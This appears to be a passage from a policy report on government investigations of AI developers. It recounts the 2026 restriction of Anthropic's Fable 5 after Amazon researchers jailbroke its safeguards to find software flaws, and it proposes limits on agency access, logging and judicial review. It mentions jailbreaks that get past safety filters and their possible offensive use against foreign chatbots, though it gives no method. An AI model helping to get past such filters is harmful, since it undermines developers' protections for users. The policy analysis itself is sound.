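The US government showed in June that it can use national security powers to press a developer hard. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

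Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, a White House official said the National Security Agency had reviewed these findings and saw sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. Another official said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

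Officials had also stopped trusting the company. In *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post article republished by The Spokesman-Review, they said they had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos and then learned that about 50 more had received it. They said Anthropic took days to name the additional organisations, one of which was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic responded that the company had not withheld the name of any partner with access.

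Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. A person familiar with the company's position said the White House had given it 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

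Outsiders can't easily decide between these accounts, because the officials spoke anonymously and Anthropic was testing its own product. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw the model. But the comparison wouldn't address the complaint about who had received Mythos.

The order's legal basis also looks doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or source code, so giving access may not count as an export. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet his order covered all foreign nationals. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of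 the risks.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company, went to court on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That could mean much more than fixing one jailbreak.

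This episode shows that officials can remove a company's main product within hours and that the company may then offer more access than the law requires. It isn't evidence that an agency misused investigative access, because the critical report came from Amazon and nobody was investigating an incident. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for reviewing models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that, without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone. A developer might therefore feel unable to refuse an investigator's informal request and worry that anything it hands over could be used to justify the next order.

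### Keeping the agency to its purpose

An incident law should allow the agency to use its findings only to establish the cause, prevent a repetition and enforce named laws. It should forbid using them to put pressure on a company in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic was already suing the government when the Trump administration ordered it to suspend its top AI models. The company alleged illegal retaliation for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the order, but clear limits on how the agency may use its findings would make such suspicions easier to test.

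The law should also keep findings out of offensive operations. In the spear-phishing example, the agency builds jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a safety filter. These help the developer repair the filter, but an intelligence service could also use them to make a foreign company's chatbot misbehave, and would then have a reason to leave the filter unrepaired. The law should require the agency to give working jailbreaks to the developer promptly. A strict ban on sharing would stop the agency from warning other departments about an attack in progress, so the law needs an exception for urgent threats, with a judge reviewing each use of the exception afterwards.

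Such rules are hard to enforce without a record of what officials did. Tlaie and Farrell propose permanent logs of who accessed what and which computations they ran, and suggest storing the logs on a blockchain. A simpler system would probably be enough. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, and two organisations would keep copies. If the developer could read the log during the investigation, it would learn what the agency suspected, so a court could hold the full version until the case closed.

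Judges could also review orders that restrict a model. In a 2026 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what technical evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An agency should have to answer these questions for every such order. In an emergency, the order could take effect immediately and expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Review may offer limited protection, because judges often defer to the government on national security and may have to rely on secret evidence.

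Public reporting would help people who aren't party to any case. The agency could publish each year how many demands it made, what kind of access it obtained, and how often it shared findings with other departments. It should withhold details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it. RUSI contrasts the EU, which set out its access powers in a published law, with the June executive order on voluntary reviews, under which the US government uses a classified threshold to determine which models it sees first.

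### Documents first, then the model

The simplest way to reduce all these risks is for an agency to ask for less access. It should start with documents and records. It should add API access only when it can write down a question it can't answer from the records, and white-box access only when it can't answer that question by rerunning the model either.

In the port incident, the agency could check the freight company's instructions from the prompts alone. It would need reruns to find out whether the suspicious web page mattered. It would need activations only if it still couldn't tell whether the agent had registered a warning. Written questions would also help a judge decide whether a demand was relevant.

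The main objection is that while the agency works through the steps, a developer may delete its logs or retire the model, and it could dispute each request to gain time. A duty to save the evidence, like the aviation rule on wreckage, can address this by applying at once, before any official sees the material. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government body can already tell a covered company to keep records it holds for 90 days, and then for another 90, while the government seeks the legal authority to read them.

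The developer should restart the saved system once in isolation before sealing it, so that investigators don't receive a copy that nobody can run. The agency can ask for a rerun before it has every document. Investigators have a good reason to ask for API access on the first day if they need to know which tool to disable while agents are still attacking other companies.
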